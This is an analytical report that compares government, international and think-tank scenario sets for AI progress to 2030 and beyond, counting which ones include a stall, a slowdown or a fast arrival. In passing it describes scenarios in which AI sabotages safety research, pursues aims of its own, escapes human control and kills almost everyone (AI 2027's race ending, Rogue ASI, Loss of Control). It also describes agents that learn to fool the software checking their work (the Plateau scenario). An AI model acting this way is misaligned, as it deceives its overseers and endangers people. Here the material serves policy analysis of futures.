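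The office moved its scale upward between the two reports. Both reports define AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. An initial AGI was at the top of the scale in 2023, but by 2026, AI that matched the average person at most cognitive tasks scored only 3. The two levels aren't identical, because the 2023 AGI could also improve itself and act in the physical world, and the office says the systems in Augmented Growth still lack some key cognitive abilities. Still, a reader who treats a 3 as moderate in both sets would badly underestimate the AI in the 2026 set.

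The highest level of AI capability in the office's main scenario set also rose. In 2023 the office kept superintelligence outside that set as a wildcard, meaning a radical outcome that was possible but unlikely by 2030. In that wildcard, AI repeatedly improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all tasks. Take-Off, a scenario in the later main set, has much the same mechanism and comes close to the same result, with AI ahead of experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks.

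The change in the middle of the scale matters most for a count of branches. In Wild West, the 2023 scenario that continued the trend, AI in 2030 still fell well short of doing most cognitive work. In the 2026 set, a continued trend leads to AI that can do most of a remote worker's job. Scenarios without transformative AI therefore fell from three in five to two in five, even as slow scenarios became more common. If AI Disrupts the Workforce is counted as a scenario with transformative AI, the number without it is two in both sets. Either way, the 2026 set has no scenario in which AI improves at its usual pace and doesn't become transformative.

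The office had good reason to think that continuing the trend would lead to more capable AI than before. It cites METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and measures the length of software tasks they can complete about half the time. METR's estimate rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. But the office warns that such figures come from structured work whose results are easy to check, and don't directly measure messier kinds of cognitive work. It also notes that gains in coding and mathematics may not carry over easily to other fields. AI could therefore stay on its software trend until 2030 and remain worse than people at most office work. None of the office's scenarios covers that outcome, so a planner who wanted to prepare for it would have to write a new one.

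### A slowdown that starts after 2028

In both of the newer slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, which leaves planners about two years of slow progress to consider. In AI Disappoints, investors pull out in 2025, five years before the horizon, so the disappointment has time to change what people study, what companies buy and where governments spend. Planners can use that scenario to consider questions raised by a long lull, such as whether the UK should maintain its AI skills and infrastructure until progress picks up again.

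According to research that the office cites, the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 11-fold (2^(24/7)) in two years, from 12 hours in February 2026 to roughly 130 hours, or about three working weeks, in February 2028.

This is longer than the tasks in the office's description of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 completes work that would take an expert days. The office may have had reliable completion in mind, while METR's figure is for a 50% success rate. The office also wrote that it did not simply extrapolate its scenarios from any one benchmark. The comparison still supports the slowdown code, because AI in the slow scenarios ends up well below the trend. It also suggests that the slowdown might have to be deeper, or start earlier, than "after 2028" implies.

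### Why neither set has a strict stall

Both sets ruled out a strict stall before the scenarios were written. In 2023 the Government Office for Science listed further improvement in the most advanced AI over the next few years among its "more certain" drivers of change, which it assumed as background to all five scenarios. Industry experts expected the next models to use about ten times as much computing power, and few people thought that shortages of data or chips would limit progress immediately. In 2026 the definition of the lowest capability score ruled out a strict stall.

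There is a fair case for this change. A government can prepare for only so many scenarios, and one in which AI barely improves may already be out of date. By 2026, AI could do some things that were still out of reach in 2030 in the AI Disappoints scenario. The newer slow scenarios are also more demanding for a policy team, because AI causes serious problems in them even without further breakthroughs.

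But the Government Office for Science's own evidence included ways progress could stop early. In 2023 it named four developments that could make the current approach falter: a shortage of computing power even at the leading laboratories, an end to the gains from making models bigger, a lack of good training data, and disappointing adoption. The 2026 report adds that public text written by people may run out before 2030 and that the design behind current models may have fundamental limits. It does not explain why such problems would arise only after 2028. The OECD paper on scenarios for 2030 did include a stall, and the office lists that paper among its references.

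The office also offered wildcards in 2023 so that policy teams could test plans against unlikely but serious shocks. The two about capability both involved faster progress: superintelligence, and technology implanted in people to enhance their minds and bodies. Neither would help a team that wanted to know what happens if AI stops improving. The office did suggest a general exercise in which users ask what would happen if something they expect to continue doesn't. A team could use this to add a stall, but it would have to think of the idea itself.

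The office argued in 2026 that more data and calculated probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty, and that policymakers can use scenarios to test their plans without likelihoods. It had also been wary of numerical forecasts in 2023, because they can leave out factors such as regulation, public acceptance and the effects of combining several AI systems. These are reasonable grounds for not putting a percentage on Slow Burn. However, the office relied on likelihood when it decided how slow its slowest scenario should be. It judged that AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively but didn't say how unlikely, so readers can't tell whether it considered a stall nearly impossible or just less useful to discuss.

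The 2030 horizon also excluded AGI arriving after that year, although experts who spoke to the Government Office for Science in 2023 gave dates for an initial AGI from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. The 2026 scenarios do include short outlooks to 2040. In the Slow Burn outlook, researchers may find new designs that lead to sudden breakthroughs, and in the Open Frontier outlook, transformative AI "may be developed within the decade". Both scenarios remain no-arrival branches because these are possibilities without a firm date. But they encourage readers to think of slow progress as a delay, as does AI Disappoints, where breakthroughs could come in the 2030s.

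### How the health department used the 2026 set

Scenarios can also be dropped after publication, when others adapt them. The Government Office for Science encourages other parts of government to adapt its work, and its report includes an example from the Department of Health and Social Care. The department wanted to test its strategies, find weak points and identify actions that would make sense in several futures. It kept the office's framework but assumed high AI capability. It thought the important question for health and care was how the UK would deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist.

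The department therefore used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each further into the future to put the health system under more extreme pressure, then looked at the effects on patients, staff and equity. All three are short branches, so the department's set left out both of the original no-arrival branches.

This choice suits some questions. A team studying whether hospitals could become too dependent on a foreign supplier will learn more from a future with powerful AI than from one without it. The department also kept adoption as an uncertainty, so it could still ask what would happen if hospitals were slow to use the technology. But the three scenarios it chose all score 4 or 5 out of 5 for adoption, and the two it left out score 1 and 3, so it also dropped the futures with the least use of AI.

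Those futures matter to a health service. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and few health workers lose their jobs to it. If the department had counted on AI to relieve a staff shortage, this scenario would be the most likely to reveal the problem. The department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, partly to check that its scenarios were credible and complete, but only after it had chosen the three fast ones.

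## Which branches do other governments and international bodies include?

Both UK sets ruled out a strict stall, but two official sets from elsewhere include one. The OECD, which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, includes a stall among its four scenarios for 2030. A security workshop that the Canadian government co-hosted in 2025 also included one. The exercise at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested only fast progress.

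### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD published its set in February 2026 as a baseline for analysing how AI might develop and what effects it could have. The evidence runs to October 2025, so the year of writing is 2025. It is a working paper, so its opinions are those of the authors, not of member countries. The authors assigned no probabilities.

The OECD team scored AI in each scenario on nine abilities, each from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. AI in 2030 under Progress Stalls has the same scores as AI in late 2024.

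| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 in Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (monitoring its own reasoning) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
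| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In Progress Stalls, a strict stall, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, although they are easier to use and built into more products. They still invent facts, lose track of long tasks and can't reliably learn new skills. The authors attribute the stall mainly to technical limits, but say a collapse in investment, public caution or government policy could also cause it. They compare it to the levelling off of passenger aircraft speeds, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots.

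Progress Slows is classified as a slowdown branch. AI becomes a useful assistant that can handle clearly defined computer tasks, but people must still set up those tasks and review important decisions. Progress Accelerates is a short-timeline branch because AI reaches human level in most or all cognitive abilities by 2030. Robots still lag behind people in this scenario, but that doesn't affect its classification.

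Progress Continues is harder to code. AI completes "many professional tasks" that would take a person about a month, and it outclasses experts in many forms of structured reasoning. But "many" may not mean most, and all nine scores are below human level. On balance, this is a no-arrival branch in which AI keeps to its trend and stays below the threshold. A coder who gave more weight to the month-long tasks could reasonably call it a short-timeline branch. In the UK's 2026 set, much the same trend ends above the threshold.

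### How the team extended the trend in task length

The OECD team also estimated the length of tasks that AI could complete about half the time in mid-2030, measured by how long they take a human expert. It used METR's data on seven kinds of task and applied a different rule in each scenario.

| Scenario | Rule | Software engineering | Web navigation | Driving without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
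| Progress Stalls | Length stops at double its 2025 level | 4 hours | 4 minutes | 3 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Progress Continues | The doubling time stays the same | 24 days | 14 days | 1 day |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% sooner than the last | Over a month | Over a month | 1 day |

For software, the starting length was 137 minutes and the doubling time seven months. If the trend continues, the length will double eight times by mid-2030, to about 35,000 minutes (137 × 2⁸), or 585 hours. The paper's figure of 24 days is therefore correct only if a day means 24 hours of work. Someone who works eight hours a day would need about 73 working days, or more than three months. The 2 days in Progress Slows likewise mean at least six ordinary working days. Comparing these figures with scenarios that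 count office days requires converting them first.

In the fastest scenario, the doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7, and so on, so even an endless series of them would take only 70 months (7 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). Taken literally, this rule means AI could complete software tasks of any length by about 2031. The team stopped extrapolating at one-month tasks because it thought the measure would no longer be useful beyond that.

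The authors call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and test other values. If each doubling came 30% sooner, the Accelerates scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration it could arrive by 2037. An arrival in 2037, 12 years after writing, would be a medium branch. But that date appears only in an annex, and none of the scenarios describes a world in which people wait that long.

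The stall also allows one more doubling from the 2025 level, so it is less strict than it looks. Even so, METR's estimate for software in February 2026, the month of publication, was 12 hours, three times the stall's limit. A planner who uses the scenario now should assume a higher plateau.

### The evidence for and against each scenario

As evidence that AI progress might stall, the OECD team cited signs that making models bigger was improving them less than developers had hoped. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, cost 15 times as much per word of output as GPT-4o, yet users of a public comparison site did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. Training models to reason step by step might also fail to help outside mathematics and coding. Developers were increasing the computing power used for this training about tenfold a year, a pace the team expected to end around 2026.

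On the other side, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The authors thought it likely that some further advances would come by 2030 and that even disappointing returns from scale would bring some improvement. They used "likely" in their case against this scenario but not in those against the other three. The paper's evidence therefore leans against a complete stall, although the authors kept that scenario in the set.

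The main argument for a slowdown is cost. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much computing power as the one before, which can't continue without enormous investment. AI-written text on the internet might also spoil the data used to train later models. But the five highest-spending US companies were expected to make $736 billion of capital investments in 2025 and 2026. The team also thought it might be reasonable to expect, within five years, another breakthrough as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models.

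Progress could continue because training runs with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 seemed possible by 2030, and scaling had worked over many orders of magnitude. GPT-5, for instance, scored 99.6% on a competition for high-school mathematicians, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. But developers might not find a way to make AI learn continually or monitor its own reasoning, and the gains from scale might stop.

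Acceleration depends on AI speeding up its own development. AI had already produced better algorithms for data centres, chip design and training, but results from experiments on programmers were mixed. AI assistants raised developers' task completion rate by 26% in one group of trials and improved completion time by 30% in another trial. In a third study, experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up. Even a large gain in coding might not help much if researchers lacked the energy or computing power to run experiments.

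The authors concluded that they could not discount any of the four scenarios. A scenario can meet that standard and still be much less probable than the others.

### Eight variants

The OECD's four main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Two variants of each scenario show what might happen if those relative rates changed.

| Variant | Main scenario | What is different |
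|---|---|---|
| AI as a Narrow Tool | Stalls | Problem solving improves for limited tasks such as coding and mathematics |
| Simple AI Agents | Stalls | AI monitors its own work better and carries out simple computer tasks alone |
| Simple Robots | Slows | Robots cope with clutter, distractions and changing light or weather |
| Socially-Limited AI | Slows | AI still struggles with groups and live conversation |
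| Forgetful AI | Continues | Weak memory and learning also hold back problem solving and social skills |
| Digital-Only AI | Continues | Physical skills barely improve, and vision advances slowly |
| Artificial General Intelligence | Accelerates | AI matches people at physical tasks as well as cognitive ones |
| Superintelligence | Accelerates | AI exceeds the most capable people at most or all tasks |

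Both variants of the stall scenario make AI better at something, which moves the scenario towards a slowdown. No variant makes AI worse or less available than in the main stall scenario. The AGI variant uses a stricter definition of AGI than most, because it requires human-level robotics. By that definition, AI in the main Accelerates scenario is transformative but not yet AGI.

Forgetful AI covers a case that the UK's 2026 set leaves out, in which progress is uneven and AI still can't do most office work. In this variant, AI can carry out multi-step tasks and produce useful creative work, but it tends to fail when a task requires it to learn something and retain it, as most jobs do. A government worried about hiring could learn more from this variant than from one in which AI progress slows or succeeds across all tasks.

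### What the experts expected

The OECD team interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. It asked them what the best systems would and wouldn't be able to do reliably in 2030, and when, if ever, AI would exceed people at most relevant abilities. A larger expert group then reviewed the scenarios.

The interviewees expected AI performance in 2030 to match the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. They expected faster gains in mathematics, programming and computer-based assistance than in robotics, creativity or long-term planning. But all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. For some, that range included the Accelerates scenario or even superintelligence by 2030, and for some it included a stall. Others doubted that AI would match people even within several decades.

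Some of the experts expected fairly slow progress until 2030 but thought AI would reach the Accelerates level in later decades. That is a forecast of a medium or long branch, which a scenario ending in 2030 cannot show. The paper acknowledges that its scenarios are not "collectively exhaustive" and gives an example of what they leave out: AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then reach a plateau.

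The nine interviews show that the scenarios at the two ends of the set were included to cover what the interviewees thought possible, while the two middle scenarios were closer to what they expected. The paper doesn't report how many interviewees held each view, and nine interviews can't establish what experts in general believe.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI that Bengio chairs, includes the four scenarios in its chapter on future capabilities. The OECD worked with the report's writers to integrate them. For each scenario, the chapter briefly describes AI in 2030, explains how progress got there and gives a historical comparison. It omits the eight variants, the ability scores and the lists of evidence for and against, and refers readers to the OECD paper for the full analysis.

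The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that progress by 2030 could range from stagnation to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance, and argues that policymakers therefore need contingency plans for several scenarios. On faster progress, it cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that developers would soon compress six years of progress into two, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%. The same chapter gives no comparable estimate for stagnation.

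The OECD paper and the safety report should count as one scenario set, because counting them separately would make strict stalls look more common than they are.

### A stall in a Canadian security workshop

About 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 to discuss AI and national security. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) adapts its scenarios from the background paper for that meeting.

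The scenario set starts from five possible paths for AI capability up to 2030: stall, plateau, fast, accelerating and exponential. Combining these with two levels of human control over AI and three possibilities for the number of leading developers gives 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3). The set includes five of them.

| Scenario | The best AI in 2030 | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Only slightly more advanced than at the time of writing | Strict stall |
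| Precarious Precipice | Matches or beats people at many tasks, but falls short of AGI | No-arrival (borderline) |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligent systems, under human control | Short |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligent system, under human control | Short |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Short |

Precarious Precipice is borderline because it may meet only one half of the definition of transformative AI. AI does "a growing portion" of computer-based tasks, which may not be most of them. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota also describe massive economic gains, and massive job losses in the most exposed occupations. A coder who considered these changes a new industrial revolution would classify the branch as short, leaving AI Stall as the only no-arrival branch.

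The paper deliberately favours extreme scenarios because they are harder to deal with and governments tend to neglect them. It argues that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would justify preparation, given how much is at stake. It leaves out a scenario in which progress stops at AGI, because developers could then run many copies of the system at high speed, which would probably lead to superintelligence almost immediately.

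This approach left out the slowdown that the original plateau path would have covered, in which AI improves somewhat but much more slowly than before. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treated that path as interchangeable with fast progress because people living through a plateau couldn't rule out an imminent breakthrough. This is a good reason to keep watching for breakthroughs, but a weaker one for merging the scenarios. Ten years of slow progress would affect investment, training and military plans very differently from ten years of fast progress, even if nobody knew in advance which was coming. The same uncertainty would apply to a stall, which they kept as a separate scenario.

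The scenario in which AI progress stalls is included as a thought experiment and described as "highly unrealistic given recent trends." It is used to set a lower limit and to isolate the effects of wider adoption. In this scenario, companies in most countries catch up with the leading developers, competition drives down prices, and anyone with a phone can use capable AI. Productivity jumps, and governments can afford to support displaced workers. Criminals and terrorists also gain better tools, and cheap autonomous weapons force armies to re-equip.

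The scenario also refers to a distant arrival date, which is rare. Its experts don't expect AGI or superintelligence to be technically possible until 2050 or later. The story ends in 2030 without AGI, so this isn't a long branch. But it gives planners a clear assumption that they have at least two decades, whereas the UK's slow scenarios leave open a breakthrough soon after 2030.

### Two fast futures at the IMF

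The IMF exercise of December 2025 had only two branches, both short. Barhoumi and colleagues explain in an appendix that the organisers wanted to prepare for events outside normal experience, so they assumed expert-level AI within five years. That timeline was in line with projections from the heads of leading AI companies but much faster than the median economic forecast. The Windfall Trust, an outside organisation, helped develop the scenarios.

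This is a sensible choice for a stress test. If the tax system can cope with AI that replaces workers across the economy within five years, it can probably cope with slower automation. However, the organisers called one of the scenarios "baseline diffusion". Economists normally use "baseline" for the outcome they expect if nothing unusual happens, but this scenario includes faster technical progress than most economic forecasters expected.

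In the baseline scenario, returns from AI fall short of expectations in 2027, investors begin to question the laboratories' projections, and companies that borrowed to build data centres get into financial trouble. AI still reaches expert level on schedule. In the OECD paper, a sharp fall in investment is one possible cause of a stall. Barhoumi and colleagues don't explain how developers maintain their pace after a similar shock.

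The exercise left out the case in which markets are wrong about the technology itself. According to research presented at the same workshop, real interest rates could rise as soon as investors expect rapid growth from AI, before that growth arrives. If AI then stalled, heavily indebted governments would have paid more to borrow without getting the growth that was supposed to help them repay. On the first day, participants discussed rules that could cope with anything from stalled progress to rapid acceleration, but the next day's exercise tested only the fast end of that range.

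### Sets about use and electricity

Canada's government has also published scenarios that are mostly about daily life. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the government's foresight organisation, Policy Horizons Canada, includes scenes set in 2035. In "AI everywhere all at once", sensors and AI systems follow people through schools, shops and stations. In "Wired for connection", people fall in love with AI agents and let them manage their friendships. In "Algorithms in the shadows", organisations have rushed to use unreliable AI, and the people it harms can't find out who is responsible.

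These three scenarios differ in how people use, trust and govern AI, not in how fast it improves. None of them describes AI that can do most cognitive work, so they are probably no-arrival branches, though this is inferred from scenes of everyday life such as dating and apartment hunting. In "Algorithms in the shadows", AI is unreliable, and a park sign tells visitors not to rely on it if they meet a bear. Policy Horizons Canada attributes the harm in this scenario mainly to careless deployment and weak safeguards, which can occur at any rate of technical progress, so the scenario doesn't necessarily imply a slowdown. The fourth scenario, "Automation's ripples and riptides", is the most likely to include transformative AI, so a count should list whether the set has an arrival branch as unknown.

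The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* has four cases for how much electricity data centres will use. In the base case, they use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3% of the world's total. The other three, Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds, reflect uncertainty about efficiency, the uptake of AI and bottlenecks in the energy sector. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Headwinds as a case in which adoption slows or a lack of infrastructure delays construction.

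Headwinds therefore doesn't count as a slowdown or stall branch here. Electricity use could be low because AI is disappointing, but also because AI is efficient or because a highly capable system doesn't yet have a grid connection. The agency's cases are also closer to the high and low versions of a forecast than to separate scenarios, so they don't belong in a count of timeline branches. The name Headwinds doesn't show that the agency has examined a stall. The agency's projections for data centre electricity use in 2035 range from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, and even the lowest is about 70% above the 415 that data centres used when it made them.

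Unlike most publishers of AI scenarios, the IEA has revised its view of how likely its cases are. In a later update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it judged that bottlenecks had made the more aggressive near-term cases less likely, but it also saw a chance of even higher demand after 2030.

### The slow end of the official sets

| Set | Written | Horizon | Strict stall | Slowdown | Other no-arrival | Short |
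|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 2025 | 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 (borderline) | 1 |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 2025 | 2030 | 1 | 0 | 1 (borderline) | 3 |
| Barhoumi and colleagues | 2025 | About 2030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Policy Horizons Canada, first three scenarios | 2026 | 2035 | 0 | 0 | 3 (inferred) | 0 |

Only the OECD set includes both a slowdown and a strict stall. Of these two branches, the Canadian security set includes only the stall, and the UK's 2026 set includes only the slowdown, in two scenarios. The sets seem to differ because the teams had different aims. The OECD team tried to cover the plausible range, so it included both. The Ottawa workshop behind the Canadian set concentrated on extremes, and a stall is more extreme than a slowdown. The UK office wanted slow scenarios that it considered likely enough to plan for.

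None of the four sets in the table has a medium or long branch, because all of them end too early. Officials could use them to rehearse several scenarios in which superintelligence arrives in 2030, but none in which it arrives in 2040.

The teams were also less independent than the number of organisations suggests. Cass-Beggs, a former head of strategic foresight at the OECD, spoke at the IMF's workshop. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada led two of the discussion groups in Ottawa. One of the OECD's nine interviewees worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped to write the UK's 2026 set. Shared contacts may help good ideas spread, but they also mean that the same gap in four sets doesn't reflect four separate judgements that it is unimportant.

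Even the two strict stalls would prepare a government for different problems. In the OECD's version, AI in 2030 still makes things up and needs close supervision, so an employer who expected it to replace staff would be disappointed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that AI becomes much more reliable and easier to control even though its other abilities barely improve, which is why businesses in their scenario adopt it so quickly. That assumption is generous, because unreliability was one of the main limits on AI in 2025 and fixing it would be considerable progress. The OECD's stall is the better starting point for a planner who wants to know what happens if AI stays roughly as capable and as unreliable as it was, but the planner would have to work out the effects on jobs and public services, because the OECD team described mainly the technology.

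## Which branches do safety researchers and AI think tanks include?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known story in which powerful AI arrives soon. Both of its endings reach superhuman AI within about three years. The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios in July 2025. One of their ten endings is a lasting stall, and up to five of the ten stop short of transformative AI. Critics accuse safety researchers of describing only futures in which powerful AI arrives soon, which is true of *AI 2027* but not of the Centre's scenarios.

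### Two endings with the same arrival

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published AI 2027, a story that follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can help with AI research, so each system speeds up work on the next. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that the company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in three weeks without AI. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and about 50 in September 2027.

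| What AI can do in the "race" ending | Date |
|---|---|
| The job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| All cognitive tasks in AI research, to the same standard | August 2027 |
| AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The story splits late in 2027, when a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to keep racing China. By then, staff have found signs that the newest AI has aims of its own and may be sabotaging safety research, and someone has leaked a memo about it to the *New York Times*. China has stolen an earlier system and is only a few months behind.

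*AI 2027* has two endings. In the race ending, the company carries on as before. The AI designs successors that share its own aims, spreads through government and industry, and kills almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, that events after the switch continue in much the same way. The difference is that the American AI probably shares its developers' aims, though the company has too little time to be sure.

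Both endings are short branches, so the slowdown ending does not count as a slowdown branch. When the committee votes, AI is already better at AI research than any person, so transformative AI has arguably arrived before the story splits. The company also slows down only relative to the race ending. If AI were making its algorithms improve 50 times as fast and the company gave up nine-tenths of that speed, they would still improve five times as fast as they would without AI, well above the trend of early 2025. The set therefore has no more variety in timing than the International Monetary Fund's exercise.

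### Why the story has no slower ending

The AI Futures Project said that its goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the story was not a recommendation. The team wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome, and added the second to also show a more hopeful result from roughly the same premises. Lifland gave AXRP another reason, that a single ending might have made the team look more confident than it was.

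Lifland said the team spent a while trying to write a longer delay, with an ending that would still turn out well if two or three months were not enough to make AI safe. They gave up because they couldn't make the necessary international politics believable, which has no bearing on whether the technology might disappoint. Lifland didn't mention any attempt at an ending in which AI research runs into technical trouble.

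The authors wrote up their best guess because they aimed for accuracy, but 2027 was their best guess only in the sense that it was the year they considered most likely for AGI. In a note added in November 2025, the AI Futures Project explained that 2027 had been the authors' modal year and that their medians were somewhat later, so they thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. A story set in the modal year can therefore be the most probable single story and still place AGI earlier than its authors expect.

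The team also kept the 2027 date partly because it was hard to change. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median. That median was later by the time of publication, but moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, because a month-by-month story is much harder to re-date than a table of assumptions.

Lifland also noted that detailed stories can leave out very dramatic events. If each month has a 3% chance of such an event, a writer who always picks the month's most likely outcome will never include one, although the chance of at least one in five years is about 84% (1 − 0.97⁶⁰). The team tried to allow for this, but Lifland thought it should have included more such events. The same reasoning applies to setbacks. A collapse in investment or the failure of a key training method may be unlikely in any given month but quite likely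 over several years. OpenBrain suffers a theft and a leak, but no long interruption to its research.

In "AI 2027", AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating everyone at everything during 2027, but the team thought this progress could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. At the slow end, it would take five years and finish around the end of 2031, which is still a short branch, less than seven years after publication. The team left other possibilities to its readers and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

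### How the authors' dates have moved

The authors have since moved their dates both earlier and later. Their newer forecasts are mostly about an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder in the story, and neither milestone requires AI that can do most cognitive work.

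| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The story, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| Lifland's median for the *AI 2027* project | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's median, about the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

The last two dates come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which adds that Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. Lifland's earlier median comes from the same three people's later forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which their dates became slightly earlier again. None of these changes affects the branch.

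The later update includes a simple model, based on coding uplift, that helps explain why the dates stay so close together. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months. If the count starts in mid-2026, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

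Large errors in the starting point change the forecast date little. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, the low end of a result from METR, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Using it would make AI's present contribution 25 times smaller but would delay the automated coder only until early 2030. With his other estimates unchanged, the doubling time would have to be about 28 months instead of five to put the date more than ten years away. In practice, a long delay requires a break in the trend, which a model with a constant doubling time can't represent.

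The group's full model produces a range of dates. It gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead found this too confident and lowered his own figures to 60% and 80%. That leaves a 20% chance of no automated coder by 2035, even if nobody slows AI down on purpose. If a 20% chance is worth planning for, that outcome should have its own scenario, but neither of the group's two big scenarios describes it.

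### The 2021 forerunner and the 2040 plan

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (August 2021), followed a single path year by year, so it isn't a scenario set. In a forum post announcing *AI 2027*, he explained that he had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but "chickened out" and published only the years up to 2026. A coder who looked only at the published years would record a no-arrival branch because the scenario stops before the years in which he intended AGI to arrive.

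The AI Futures Project published its next big scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes the negotiated slowdown between the United States and China, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group called it "a recommendation, not a prediction", the reverse of how it had described its earlier story. The group also told Axios that people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it, which helps explain why the plan delays superintelligence rather than avoiding it altogether.

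This plan is also a single storyline, so it doesn't count as a set. If it did, it would be a short branch that includes a treaty. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. An economy that needs so little human labour has already been transformed, within about ten years of writing. A coder who relied on the plan's title would mistake it for a medium branch, because superintelligence arrives 14 years after writing.

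In January 2026 the AI Futures Project also published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, whose title presupposes that superhuman AI arrives. The group has kept powerful AI in the near future across these works.

### Ten endings from one think tank

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, arranges its five scenarios by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. The researchers stopped updating the content in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, so the two sets have the same starting point.

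| Scenario | Ending | Ends in | The best AI by then | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter | 2029 | Useful assistants, only slightly better at long tasks | Strict stall |
| Plateau | Decentralised Mayhem | 2029 | Agents that work reliably for longer | Slowdown (borderline) |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy | 2028 or 2029 | Agents that do much office work under supervision | No-arrival (borderline) |
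| Big AI | Silicon Blackmail | 2028 or 2029 | Agents that run business operations but can't lead research | No-arrival (borderline) |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia | 2032 | Superhuman systems under human control | Short |
| Diplomacy | Unstable Pause | 2031 | Research intuition equal to specialists in most fields | Short |
| Arms Race | Hot War | 2028 | Writes most software and helps to direct battles | No-arrival (borderline) |
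| Arms Race | Multipolar World | 2029 | Secret systems that could transform the economy | Short |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution | 2032 | Superintelligence | Short |
| Take-off | Loss of Control | 2032, with an epilogue to 2196 | Superintelligence | Short |

Two endings have different closing years because the website and the PDF tell them differently.

In the Plateau scenario, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026, partly because agents learn during training to fool the software that checks their work. The scenario's two endings differ in whether one last giant training run succeeds.

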